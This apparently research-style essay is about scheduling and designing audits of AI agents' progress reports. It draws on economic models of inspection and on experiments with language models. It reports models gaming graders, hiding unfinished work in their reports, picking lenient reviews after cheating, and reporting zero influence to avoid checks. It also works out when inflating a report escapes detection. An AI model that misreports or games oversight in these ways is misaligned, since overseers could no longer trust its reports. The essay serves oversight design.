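A drop in false reports after a warning doesn't prove that incentives caused them, because a warning can also make a careless agent more careful. Announcing checks of different strengths gives better evidence. In a task with 258 existing coding errors, DeepSeek v4 Pro was supposed to install a check that covered every file and then fix whatever it found. When the instructions didn't mention a grader, it left errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs. That rate fell less when the instructions said a simple text-matching script would grade the work than when they said a senior engineer would. The model's reasoning often included guesses about what the script would look for, and a merely careless agent would have no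 reason to fit its shortcuts to what a grader would miss.

Researchers can also compare an agent's private reasoning with what it reports. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked whether its work on a similar task was complete and correct, its reasoning acknowledged in 92% of cases that it wasn't, but its reply disclosed this in only 33%. The model could also choose between two reviews of its work. After cheating, it almost always chose the one that would miss the problem, and after honest work it always chose the more thorough one. Limited ability can't explain either result. It better explains cases where an agent repeats a false claim even in private, as the models in Wang and colleagues' tests did when asked again about tasks they had wrongly called complete.

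A false report can also be a habit learned from earlier rewards. If graders favoured confident summaries during training, an agent may go on writing them without considering whether anyone will check. Its overclaiming would come from those past incentives, so a nearer audit would not change it. To distinguish this habit from carelessness, developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that verifies reports and the other with a grader that accepts them unchecked. If overclaims became more common only under the second grader, training would be the cause, and correcting the grader would address the problem more directly than moving the audit.

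## When the content of a report decides whether it is checked

A supervisor of many agents may visit those that report being blocked and leave alone those that report being on track. After session three of the 40-module conversion, the agent would then be checked at once if it reported "blocked", but not until two reports later if it reported "on track". Such a check is report-dependent, meaning that its probability depends on the report's content.

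When admissions of trouble trigger checks, the records can mislead anyone who later studies them. Candid reports will tend to come right before a check and rosy ones long before it, even if being close to a check does not make any agent more honest.

An agent may also have good reasons not to report trouble immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that depend on a human with limited attention. In that model, a blocked agent does best to search for the answer itself and ask only after a certain number of searches have failed. Language models also differ in when they call for help, so the absence of an alarm means different things from different models. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the accuracy models implicitly required of themselves before acting without a human ranged from 53% to more than 100% and had little to do with how accurate they believed they were.

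### How checking the boldest claims rewards silence

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, analyses checks that depend on what a report says, though it studies explanations rather than progress reports. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question, called a factor, influenced its answer. A verifier can test a rating by replacing that factor several times and counting how often the answer changes.

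In one question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an engineering interview and John did well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to pick who was good at maths. It picked John and rated the influence of gender at 0, although changing the gender changed its answer.

Every test requires extra calls to the model, so the verifier can test only some factors. For each factor tested, the model receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between its rating and the measured influence. Suppose that replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, so its true influence is 0.5, and the verifier tries three replacements. The measured influence will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a truthful rating of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083. The average penalty is 0.123 for a rating of 0.3 and 0.333 for a rating of 0. The truthful rating has the lowest average penalty as long as the chance of a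 test doesn't depend on the rating.

Now suppose the verifier tests factors in proportion to the importance the model reports for them. A model that rates every factor at 0 faces no tests and loses nothing, while a truthful one loses 0.083 per test. Rating everything at 0 is now the better choice, although the scoring formula is the same. The model can also avoid any loss by naming only factors that always change the answer, because the verifier measures those without error.

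A truthful model has an incentive to stay silent because the check is noisy. If every measurement were exact, the model would lose nothing by being checked. An honest progress report can hurt the agent for a similar reason, for instance if it triggers a test that sometimes fails correct code. The check may also interrupt the agent's work.

A bonus for each reported factor that the verifier tests, meant to discourage omissions, would reward the model for claiming influence for factors that had none. A rating of p for an irrelevant factor loses p² in a test, so with a bonus of 0.25, a rating of 0.2 gains 0.21 per test. Similarly, a supervisor who rewarded agents for every problem they disclosed might receive long lists of trivial or invented problems.

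### A minimum chance of a check

Zhang and colleagues propose an audit floor, which is a minimum probability of being checked that no report can lower. The verifier reserves part of its budget for tests spread evenly over all factors and allocates the rest in proportion to claimed importance. A model that rates every factor's importance at 0 still faces the reserved tests and does badly on them. The floor doesn't require a larger budget.

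The noisier the tests, the larger the floor must be. If every factor has an influence of 0.5 and each test uses three replacements, a silent model loses 0.333 in each reserved test, while a truthful one loses 0.083 in every test. The truthful model therefore loses less overall once the floor exceeds 25% of the budget. With ten replacements per test, the threshold falls to about 9%. The theorem behind these figures compares truthful reports only with complete silence, so some partly distorted reports might still lose less than truthful ones.

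The researchers therefore also simulated an agent that always gives the report with the highest expected score. They used influences measured when five language models each answered 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, for a total of 4,000 cases.

| How the verifier chooses factors | Truthful ratings | Real influence reported as zero | Influence overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to claimed importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
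| In proportion, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Regardless of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under the first rule, 63.1% of ratings were truthful. The same share became overstatements when the verifier offered a bonus, which suggests that most of the truthful ratings were for irrelevant factors, whose true rating is 0. The simulated agent still seems to have hidden nearly every real influence.

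A 10% floor raised the share of truthful ratings to about 98%, and the result held under two other scoring formulas. The floor also made truthful rating better than complete silence in almost all cases. A floor below 25% was presumably enough because many factors always or never changed the answer, which left little noise in the tests.

### Whether language models use the loophole

In the menu experiment described earlier, the five language models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, also chose between silence and truth themselves. With the payoffs listed, they nearly always chose silence when the verifier followed their claims and truth when it ignored them. But the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so the result shows little more than that they can read the listed payoffs.

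They did worse without the payoffs, although the prompt still told them to maximise their reward. Under the proportional rule, the prompt also told them that the verifier would almost never audit a factor they rated at 0. An agent that isn't told about such a loophole may take longer to find it.

In another experiment, models played repeated rounds and saw their running score, the factors the verifier had tested and the results. Testing in proportion to claims led to more silence and larger errors, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much weaker than with listed payoffs. It was clearer in a 20-round version with the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap between the two audit rules appeared early and then stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues treat these results as evidence of the direction of the effect, not of where behaviour would settle.

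These weak effects are only somewhat reassuring, because a model can adapt to an audit rule without understanding it. If silence avoided penalties during reinforcement learning, training would make it more common, even in a model that never reasoned about why.

Explanations also differ from progress reports because a model may have no access to what influenced its answer. In one case, replacing any of ten paragraphs changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer, but the model named only one of them as important. An agent reporting on software modules can consult its test results, so it has less excuse for leaving out a failure. The argument for an audit floor applies in both settings, but the 10% figure comes from these explanations and their scoring rule.

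### Checking the answers that surprise

A supervisor may check whatever seems surprising instead of looking for alarms. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse this habit in a theoretical model of a user who consults an AI system. The company behind the system wants the user to believe that the system's advertised reliability applies to the user's topic, where it may be less reliable. The company decides in advance how the system will turn its estimates into answers, and the user knows this policy.

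A reliable system gives bolder answers because it relies more on its evidence and less on what the user already believed. A less reliable system can therefore imitate it by moving its answers further from the user's expectation. The company loses reputation in three ways:

- The answers themselves can give the system away if they are spread differently from those of a system as reliable as advertised.
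- A check hurts a less reliable system even when its answer is honest, because its honest answers tend to be further from the truth.
- A check hurts more if the system has moved the answer away from its own best estimate.

Suppose a system honestly moves 30% of the way from the user's expectation to its new evidence, while a system as reliable as advertised would move 97% of the way. Suppose also that the first system's best estimate is 10 units above what the user expects. If the user checks all answers with the same probability, the company's best policy is as follows.

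| Chance of a check | Honest answer, above expectation | Answer given, above expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 18.0 |
| 25% | 10 | 11.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10.6 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration, but some remains even when the user checks every answer. A slight exaggeration makes the answers look noticeably more like those of the better system but adds only a tiny error for a check to reveal.

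The direction changes if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. In a numerical example with the same system, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches the user's expectation towards 25% for a very surprising one. The system then pulls its answer towards the user's expectation in about 85% of cases and exaggerates only when its estimate is furthest from that expectation. The user never rewards agreement, but is less likely to check an answer that agrees. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honest answers optimal in their model.

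The paper did not test the theory on real systems. The theory concerns uncertain estimates, so an agent's forecast of its finishing date is a closer parallel than its count of finished modules. If a supervisor looked closely only at forecasts that depart from the plan, an agent would have reason to keep its forecast near the plan. This would hide both delays and unexpectedly fast progress.

In this model, a surprising answer is more likely to come from the reliable system, so a user who cares only about accuracy gains less from checking it than from checking an expected one. Extra checks on surprising answers make sense if a wrong one would do enough extra harm, for example by leading the user to abandon a plan that was working.

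### Suspending inspections after an admission

In the models so far, a lower chance of a check has undermined honesty, but a supervisor can also reduce checks in a way that supports it. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models a regulator and a firm that must comply with a rule. The firm's effort makes compliance more likely, but breaches sometimes happen anyway. The firm can see whether it is complying, while the regulator can find out only through a costly inspection. The regulator is also limited in how severely it can punish the firm.

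Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest equilibrium for the regulator in which the firm always makes its best effort and reports every breach at once. In this equilibrium, the firm pays no fines while it reports that it complies, but the regulator inspects it at regular intervals. Once the firm admits a breach, the regulator suspends inspections and charges a continuing fine until the firm reports that it complies again. If an inspection exposes a false report, the firm receives the maximum penalty.

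The firm also pays a one-off fine when it admits a new breach, and this fine grows with the time since the last inspection. Without this increase, the firm might hide a breach and hope to fix it before the inspector arrives, much as an agent might hope that its work will catch up with an inflated report. The fine has to be low soon after an inspection because the firm still has plenty of time to fix a breach in secret. Shortly before the next inspection, the firm is unlikely to manage this and will admit the breach even if the fine is high.

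Suppose an event that can change the firm's state happens about once a month, and that full effort gives a 90% chance of compliance each time. Effort costs 1 a month, the firm discounts the future at 10% a month, and the worst penalty leaves it with a loss of 30. The regulator should then inspect about every 2.4 months, according to Achim and Knoepfle's formulas. The one-off fine for admitting a breach is zero right after an inspection, 2.5 after one month, 9.2 after two and 13.8 just before the next inspection. The firm also pays about 1.6 a month until it complies again.

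A compliant firm could avoid inspections by falsely admitting a breach, but it has no reason to, because it would have to pay these fines and an inspection would cost it nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' model, agents could make the report that avoided checks without penalty. A supervisor can therefore relax checks after a report only if agents have no reason to make that report falsely.

The same two-phase scheme also requires continued checks on good news, which regulators may be tempted to drop. Achim and Knoepfle cite Boeing, which by 2018 was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX then killed 346 people, and US congressional investigators largely blamed insufficient oversight by the aviation regulator.

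Some field evidence on rewarding admissions comes from *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), which studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces or waives penalties for facilities that promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Regulators later paid less attention to facilities that had disclosed violations, especially those with good past records. Compliance at the disclosing facilities also improved, although facilities that were already improving may have been more willing to disclose.

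The threat of a check still seems to matter in this programme. Toffel and Short cite their own earlier finding that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them. They also cite research suggesting that firms keep quiet about their most significant violations.

Harsh treatment of admissions can also discourage checking. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports a common view that firms audit themselves too little because they fear that others will use the findings against them. An AI agent that is penalized whenever it admits a shortfall could likewise learn not to run the tests that would reveal one. Its reports would then contain fewer lies but more errors, and comparing the reports with the agent's own records would not reveal those errors.

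### Which progress reports to check

Suppose ten agents are each converting 40 modules. After session three, six are on schedule and four are behind, and each reports either "on track" or "behind". As in the earlier illustration, an agent gains 1 from good news and loses 5 if a check exposes a false report, which a check has a 60% chance of doing. An agent also loses 0.5 whenever it is checked, even if its report was honest, because the check interrupts its work. A dishonest agent therefore loses an average of 3.5 when it is checked.

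| Which reports the supervisor checks | Chance of a check after "on track" | Chance after "behind" | Net gain from hiding a shortfall | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only alarming reports | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0 |
| All alarming reports, with a 10% floor | 10% | 100% | 1.15 | 1.0 |
| All reports equally | 35% | 35% | −0.05 | 3.5 |
| Only good news | 30% | 0% | −0.05 | 1.8 |
| Mostly good news, with a 10% floor | 32% | 10% | −0.07 | 2.3 |

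Checking only alarming reports works worst. All four agents that are behind do better by claiming to be on track, so the supervisor receives no alarming reports and never checks anything. This would happen even if good news brought no benefit, because an agent would still lose 0.5 by admitting it was behind and nothing by lying.

A 10% floor doesn't solve the problem here. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the floor only had to outweigh the downside of noisy tests, but here it also has to outweigh what the agent gains by reporting good news. A supervisor who wants to check every alarm would also need to check at least 43% of the "on track" reports. The right floor depends on what an agent can gain by lying, so 10% is not a general rule.

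Checking only good news deters lying with the fewest checks, because good news is what a dishonest agent would want to report. Older economic models apply the same principle to cases where the suspicious report is the one that claims too little. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes two of these models, one about borrowers whose returns a lender can verify only at a cost and one about people who understate their wealth.

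The chance of a check should also rise with the size of the claim. In Das and colleagues' model, the audit probability needed to deter a false report rises with the payment the report would bring and falls with the size of the penalty. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study students who report their own exam scores. They derive the most efficient rule that makes telling the truth every student's best choice and never penalises an honest student. Students who claim a score below a cut-off receive the cut-off score without a check. Above the cut-off, the chance of a check rises with the score claimed.

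If the conversion gave credit in proportion to the modules reported, with a cut-off of 12 and no credit for an agent caught lying, the rule would have a 37% chance of checking a claim of 19 modules, a 50% chance for 24 and a 70% chance for all 40. But the rule assumes that checks are exact. If checks are noisy, it would sometimes punish honest agents, and Meir and colleagues find that the alternatives need more checks or give less accurate scores.

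If a supervisor never checks admissions of delay, an agent that is behind can also invent a reason, such as blaming a missing software library for its own mistake. An agent that is on schedule can pretend to be behind to avoid interruptions, if reporting good news no longer benefits it.

The last rule in the table addresses both problems by checking one admission in ten. If good news brought no benefit, an agent that is on schedule would lose 0.35 on average by falsely reporting "behind", compared with 0.16 by honestly reporting "on track". For the ten agents, this rule requires about half a check more than checking only good news. It also gives the supervisor some chance of catching an invented excuse.

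An agent that reports being blocked may still need help straight away. The supervisor can supply the missing password or decision without opening the agent's records, and then check the report with the usual 10% probability. That way, the agent can ask for help without guaranteeing an audit.

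## How to schedule audits over a long task

On a long task, a supervisor has to decide when to audit as well as which reports to audit. It can announce the dates in advance or audit without warning. Most economic models of this choice concern how hard an agent works between audits. Fewer concern what the agent reports, and the best timing for encouraging effort isn't always the best for encouraging honest reports.

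### Fixed dates or surprise inspections

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random, and the harder the firm is working when one arrives, the more likely its quality is to be high afterwards. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and an inspection publicly reveals its actual quality. A regulator pays for each inspection, commits to a plan in advance and wants the firm to make its best effort at all times.

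Effort benefits the firm only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. Varas and colleagues show that the firm will make its best effort if this condition holds at every moment:

E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ k(r + λ)/λ

T is the time until the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the rate at which shocks arrive, and k is the cost of effort. A distant inspection motivates the firm less because the firm discounts the future and because another shock may wipe out the effect of today's effort before the inspection. The threshold formula for inflated reports has the same structure, but uses the chance that the work catches up with the report instead of the chance of a shock.

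Suppose the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, a shock arrives every two years on average, and k is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.6. If the regulator announces its dates, it has to inspect at least every ten months. If an inspection is equally likely at every moment, an average of one every 13 months is enough.

Random inspections cost less here because fixed dates make the firm's incentive to work uneven. The incentive is far stronger than necessary just before a known date and barely strong enough just after one. If the gaps were longer, the firm would slack after each inspection and then work hard to pass the next, which Varas and colleagues call window dressing. A constant chance of inspection keeps the incentive just strong enough all the time.

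Fixed dates are better when the regulator mainly wants information. A surprise inspection may come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn, whereas a scheduled review can wait until the regulator has become uncertain again. If both aims matter, the best plan may combine scheduled and random inspections. The regulator leaves the firm alone for a set period, inspects with some probability when the period ends, and after that inspects at random at a constant rate. With the numbers above and a quiet period of six months, it would inspect 52% of firms at the six-month mark and the rest at a rate of 0.9 a year. A supervisor of many agents could run such a plan with two lists, one of recently checked agents and one of the rest.

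Varas and colleagues note that US restaurants get surprise hygiene inspections, while aircraft undergo certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. By the same logic, surprise checks suit a supervisor who wants an agent to keep running its tests, and a scheduled review suits one who must decide at a known point whether to continue the project. But in their model, the firm never reports anything, the regulator can't fine it, and inspections are always accurate.

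The best schedule also depends on the kind of work. Achim and Knoepfle cite a model in which fixed inspection dates are best when the agent has to achieve a breakthrough, and random ones are best when it has to prevent a breakdown. In the model, a breakthrough, a breakdown or a failed inspection ends the project. An agent that neglects the search for a breakthrough prolongs the project, so the project will probably still be running when a distant inspection arrives, and a known date can deter the agent. An agent that neglects to maintain a server makes an early breakdown more likely, which could end the project before a distant inspection. To deter this agent, inspections have to be possible at any moment.

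Converting software modules is closer to the first case, and keeping the converted system running is closer to the second. But module conversion progresses in small steps, and an agent that does it badly can also break things.

In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), an employer pays a worker a fixed wage and chooses when and how closely to monitor the worker's effort. The employer can buy any signal about that effort, but more informative signals cost more. If the worker must always make an effort, the employer does best to rely on rare bad news that arrives at random, and to dismiss the worker as soon as it arrives. This bad news becomes rarer and more reliable the longer the worker has been employed, because the worker has more to lose from dismissal. The result doesn't necessarily favour fewer but more thorough checks late in an agent's task, because the job in Wong's model has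 no fixed end, whereas an agent with ten reports to write has less future work to lose after each one.

### Pollution on unwatched days

Field evidence shows that people prepare for predictable checks. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied air-quality monitoring in the United States, where many sites measured airborne particles on only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency published the dates before each year began. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on both monitored and unmonitored days.

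| Monitoring schedule | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% |
| One day in six, after a month with pollution above the annual limit | More than 7% |
| One day in six, after the site had closed | No detectable difference |
| One day in three | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Every day, compared on the same one-in-six calendar | No detectable difference |

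The average difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days is about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. It comes mainly from periods when a county risked breaking the limit, which could bring costly restrictions on local industry. When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days rather than shifted their pollution to other days.

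Local governments may have contributed to the pattern. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. These warnings can explain only part of the pattern, since the schedule seems to have influenced about 100 of the 6,232 issued.

Sites monitored every third day showed almost no difference, which suggests that doubling the frequency could remove most of the problem. However, regulators often chose the more frequent schedules for more polluted areas, so the sites may have differed in other ways. Zou also found signs of the same behaviour at some of these sites, which had no daily monitor nearby.

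This can happen without anyone falsifying a measurement, because readings that are accurate for each monitored day can still give a misleading picture of the year. An audit that checks only the current state of an agent's work has the same weakness, because the agent can tidy up just before the audit. However, Zou's evidence is about what local polluters and governments did, not how honestly anyone reported it.

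### Keeping to the plan

Random inspections lose their advantage if the supervisor can't be trusted to carry them out. *Relational enforcement*, by Achim and Knoepfle, models a regulator and a firm that reports its own breaches. The firm is always honest in equilibrium, so each inspection costs money and only confirms what the regulator already knows, which tempts the regulator to skip it. A fixed date gives the regulator a reason to inspect, because the firm would notice a missed inspection immediately and stop making an effort. When dates are random, the firm can't tell whether the regulator skipped an inspection or none was due.

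Achim and Knoepfle prove that a regulator who can't commit gains nothing from random timing, but one who can commit would save money with it. They suggest that one body could plan the inspections and another carry them out, or that the regulator could keep public records of which cases it sampled. A supervisor of AI agents could have a program pick the checks at random and run them. That should make commitment easier than it is for a government inspector, as long as nobody switches the program off when money is short.

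A supervisor who can't commit to a plan in advance may get less effort when checks become cheaper. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a funder, such as an aid donor, that continually decides whether to support a recipient. The recipient's quality can decline, and the funder notices only if it pays for an inspection. There are no fines, and the funder provides money whenever it believes quality is probably good enough.

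In the equilibria with effort, the funder doesn't inspect for a while after an inspection finds high quality, and the recipient makes no effort during that time. The funder gradually loses trust until it begins to inspect at random, and the recipient then makes some effort. If an inspection finds low quality, the funder stops paying. The relationship may end there, or the recipient may work as hard as it can to regain the funding, in which case the funder inspects after a fixed time.

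The quiet period is part of the reward for passing an inspection. When inspections become cheaper, the funder inspects more often and the quiet period shrinks. A recipient that was only just willing to make an effort may then give up. Achim and Knoepfle show that this can happen, but not that it is typical. The result also depends on the funder inspecting whenever it wants to know more. If the funder could commit to inspecting at a fixed rate, it could keep the recipient working all the time.

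The recipient's reports can help only in some phases of this relationship. While it is receiving money, it wants to avoid inspections, so it would always claim that all is well, and the claim would carry no information. Once it has lost the money, it wants an inspection as soon as its quality has recovered, and announcing the recovery can help the funder time the inspection. In equilibrium, some of these announcements are false, because if all were true, the funder would have no reason to verify them.

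Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, find another way that cheaper auditing can reduce compliance. An administrator repeatedly advances money to an agency that is either honest or opportunistic. An opportunistic agency keeps the money whenever it knows that no audit is possible, but if an audit is possible, it may deliver the project to receive more money later. After an agency passes its first inspection, the administrator sometimes funds it without an audit.

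When audits are cheap, the administrator needs more confidence that the agency is honest before it relaxes. Passing the first inspection must therefore be stronger evidence of honesty, and in equilibrium it is, because fewer opportunists deliver the project. Suppose half of all agencies are honest, a project is worth 10 and costs 6, an audit has a 50% chance of inspecting the project, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the cost of an audit falls from 2 to 1, the formulas give these results.

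| | Audit costs 2 | Audit costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists that deliver the first inspected project | 25% | 11% |
| Agencies that keep their funding | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Projects delivered in the long run, as a share of those possible | 60% | 54% |
| Total value to the administrator | 7.0 | 11.0 |

The administrator is better off even though agencies deliver fewer projects, because it wastes less money on opportunists and pays less for audits. So a supervisor who judges cheaper checks only by how often agents comply could reject an improvement.

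### Scoring a single forecast

The effort models offer little guidance on how to judge a series of reports. Deb, Pai and Said (2018) study that problem in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*. In their model, a politician who wants to hire a good election forecaster watches one make predictions during an earlier campaign. The forecaster receives new evidence in each period, and a good forecaster's evidence is more accurate than a weak one's. Good and weak forecasters both want the job. After the election, the politician compares the predictions with the result and decides whether to hire the forecaster.

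If the politician could see the evidence, it would make sense to reward consistency as well as accuracy, because accurate evidence points in the same direction more often. But a forecaster can fake consistency by repeating the same prediction. Suppose the politician hires anyone who makes at least four correct reports out of five. If a forecaster's first two pieces of evidence conflict and the forecaster reports both honestly, one of those reports must be wrong. The forecaster can then be hired only if the other three reports all agree, so the best strategy is to pick a side and ignore any evidence against it.

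Deb and colleagues prove that only two kinds of hiring rule lead good forecasters to report truthfully throughout. One ignores the reports. The other hires the forecaster only if a single prediction, made at a date chosen in advance, turns out to be right. The second is more useful, but how useful depends on the date. Suppose each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a weak one, and each forecaster predicts the outcome that most of the evidence supports.

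| Pieces of evidence so far | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 73.3% | 24.7 |
| 25 | 99.96% | 84.6% | 15.3 |

The politician should test the prediction made after the fifth piece of evidence. Before that point, even a good forecaster knows too little to stand out, and after it, the weak forecaster catches up. A prediction from just before the election would be more accurate but would reveal less about the forecaster's ability.

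Li's model of two successive reports gave a more mixed answer, partly because Li's supervisor needs the reports to make an investment decision, while the politician in this model wants only to know which forecasters are good. The result also requires an outcome with only two possible values and a hiring rule without randomness. Over a long enough campaign, a rule that hires some forecasters with a probability between zero and one can do better.

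A supervisor could apply this method to a question such as "Will you finish by session ten?" by scoring only the answer given after session five. The other answers would not affect the agent's score, so it could revise them freely. But if the agent also benefits from sounding optimistic, it would have a reason to inflate the unscored answers. The method suits a supervisor choosing between agents better than one who relies on every forecast.

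Counts of finished modules don't need this method, because the supervisor can score every count against the logs without rewarding the counts for agreeing with each other.

### A task with ten reports

A hypothetical task with ten reports shows how different audit schedules compare. As before, the agent gains 1 by inflating a report and has an expected loss of 3 × 0.72ᵈ, where d is the distance to the next check, so inflating is worthwhile when d is four or more. Each check covers all reports since the last one, but misses any inflated claim that later work has already made true.

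| When the supervisor checks | Reports worth inflating | Expected number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| After report 10 | 1–6 | 1 |
| After reports 5 and 10 | 1 and 6 | 2 |
| After reports 4, 8 and 10 | None | 3 |
| With a 12% chance after each of reports 1–9, and always after report 10 | None | 2.08 |
| After reports 5 and 10, with a 9% chance after reports 1 and 6 | None | 2.18 |
| With a 12% chance after every report, including the last | All ten | 1.2 |

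To calculate the expected loss under random checks, let D(m) be the loss from inflating a report that m more reports will follow. The last report always faces a check, so D(0) = 3. After any earlier report, the supervisor checks immediately with probability h, at an average loss to the agent of 3. If there is no check, the agent moves on to the next report, and discounting and the chance of catching up reduce its remaining expected loss by 28%. This gives

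D(m) = 3h + (1 − h) × 0.72 × D(m − 1)

With h = 0.12, D(1) = 0.36 + 0.88 × 0.72 × 3 = 2.26. The loss then falls in smaller and smaller steps, to 1.31 with four reports to come and 1.02 with nine. It never drops below 1, so the agent has no reason to inflate any report. The expected number of checks is 9 × 0.12 + 1 = 2.08.

The random schedule needs fewer checks than the fixed one for the reason Varas and colleagues identified. With three fixed checks, the expected loss is 3 for report 4, far more than necessary, and only 1.12 for report 5. Random checks keep the loss just above 1 for the early reports. On tasks of twelve or more reports, a 12% chance of checking each report is slightly too low, but 12.3% is enough for a task of any length. This means checking about one report in eight, compared with one in four under a fixed schedule.

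With random checks alone, the supervisor would make no check before the last report in 32% of tasks, so even an honest agent's mistakes could go unnoticed until the end. The schedule with a fixed review halfway and a 9% chance of a check after reports 1 and 6 avoids this with almost the same amount of checking. It places the random checks where the next fixed check is farthest away.

The 12% schedule also leaves little room for error. If each check had a 50% chance of exposing a false report instead of 60%, the first five reports would become worth inflating, while under the schedule with three fixed checks only reports 1 and 5 would. To deter inflation, the supervisor would then need either random checks with a probability of about 16% (2.4 expected checks in total) or four fixed checks. A supervisor who is unsure how well its checks work should therefore choose a higher probability than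 the formula requires.

All these figures assume that the agent understands the schedule and responds to it, which language models don't always do.

### Building the schedule

The supervisor should first arrange for each report to be dated and stored where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, an agent that inflated reports 1 to 3 could rewrite them before the supervisor checks them after report 4, and the supervisor would find nothing wrong. Every calculation above assumes that the supervisor still has the original reports.

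Checks should then compare each interim claim with logs from when the agent made it. This rules out catching up, so only discounting reduces the agent's expected loss. In the ten-report task, the loss for the first report under a single final check becomes 3 × 0.9⁹, or 1.16. One check would therefore deter inflation in all ten reports. On longer tasks, the supervisor would need a fixed check every eleven reports, or a random check after about one report in 21.

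Reading logs saves more checks in this example than changing the dates does. But it works only if the software records the agent's actions independently and the checker can still find an old false claim in that record. A single final check must have at least a 52% chance of exposing a false claim. The figures also leave out the extra time needed to check ten reports instead of one.

If the supervisor adds random checks, it should tell the agent the probability of a check but make the draw for each report only after receiving it. Neither the agent nor anyone helping it should be able to find out in advance which reports the supervisor will check. The probability should also have a minimum, so that a reassuring report can't lower it too far. Random checks depend on the supervisor keeping its commitment to carry them out, and a public record of past draws would help show that it does.

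The last report needs a guaranteed check. If the chance of a check were only 12%, the agent's expected loss from inflating that report would be 0.36. Its expected loss from inflating earlier reports would also fall, because part of that loss comes from the final check. This is why all ten reports are worth inflating in the last row of the table. Without a guaranteed final check, the supervisor would have to check every report with a probability of at least one in three to deter inflation.

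If the agent has no stake in what happens after its last session, the supervisor needs a consequence that takes effect before that session ends, such as withholding acceptance of the work. Even if the final check doesn't deter false reports, it protects the supervisor from accepting unfinished work.

Finally, an agent should lose little or nothing by admitting a shortfall as soon as it appears in the logs. Otherwise, it can lose more by admitting bad news than it risks by hiding it. But the supervisor shouldn't be as lenient with an agent that corrects an earlier false report. If it were, an agent under the 12% schedule could inflate its first report, correct it in the second, and gain 1 against an expected loss of 0.36. With fixed checks after reports 4, 8 and 10, it could inflate the first three reports, correct them in report 4, and lose nothing.

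Under the 12% schedule, a penalty of just over 1 for a correction made one report late would remove this advantage. Later corrections would need a slightly higher penalty, much like the fines in *Relational enforcement* that rise with the time since the last inspection. The agent would still lose much less by correcting a false report than the 5 it would lose if a check exposed it. To apply the penalty fairly, the supervisor has to know when the agent first had evidence of the shortfall. If the logs don't show this, the supervisor may punish an agent that has only just discovered its mistake.

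## How to test whether distance to a check changes an agent's honesty

No published experiment appears to have varied only the distance to a check for an AI agent, though several come close. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) compared immediate with delayed verification, starting both conditions from the same answers. But it put three language models among four peers that gave wrong answers and studied what the group came to believe, not how honestly anyone reported. *DecepEval* (2026) put agents under pressure in long tasks, for instance by warning that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty, which changes the incentive to be honest rather than the distance to a check. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied how readily a simulated customer checked what an agent said, but did not tell the agent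 about this variation.

Wang and colleagues used scripted scenarios that froze a task at a chosen point, as a test of distance should, but they never told the agent that a check was coming. The experiment with the slow chart program restarted one run under different notices, but it compared only an immediate check with no check.

### One history, several notices

Suppose an agent is converting 120 modules over 15 sessions, planning to convert eight per session. After session three, it has converted 19 instead of 24. The experimenter saves the agent's full state at this point, including the messages, files and logs, and starts many copies from it. Each copy reads one of four notices before writing its third report: the next check will come immediately after this report, after three more reports, after nine more, or never.

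The notice also varies what the check covers. The auditor either compares every progress report with the logs from when it was written or looks only at the finished code. If the agent responds to incentives, distance should affect its honesty only in the first case, because a check of the code can't expose a false interim report.

The third variation is whether the agent knows the date of the check. To hide the date at an average distance of three, the notice can say that the check will come at a random point between now and six reports from now. For an average of nine, the range is six to twelve. With the earlier penalty and discount factor, and an auditor who reads dated logs, hiding the date hardly changes the expected loss from inflating a report, which rises from 2.19 to 2.24 at a distance of three. A large difference in behaviour would therefore suggest that knowing the date matters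 in itself.

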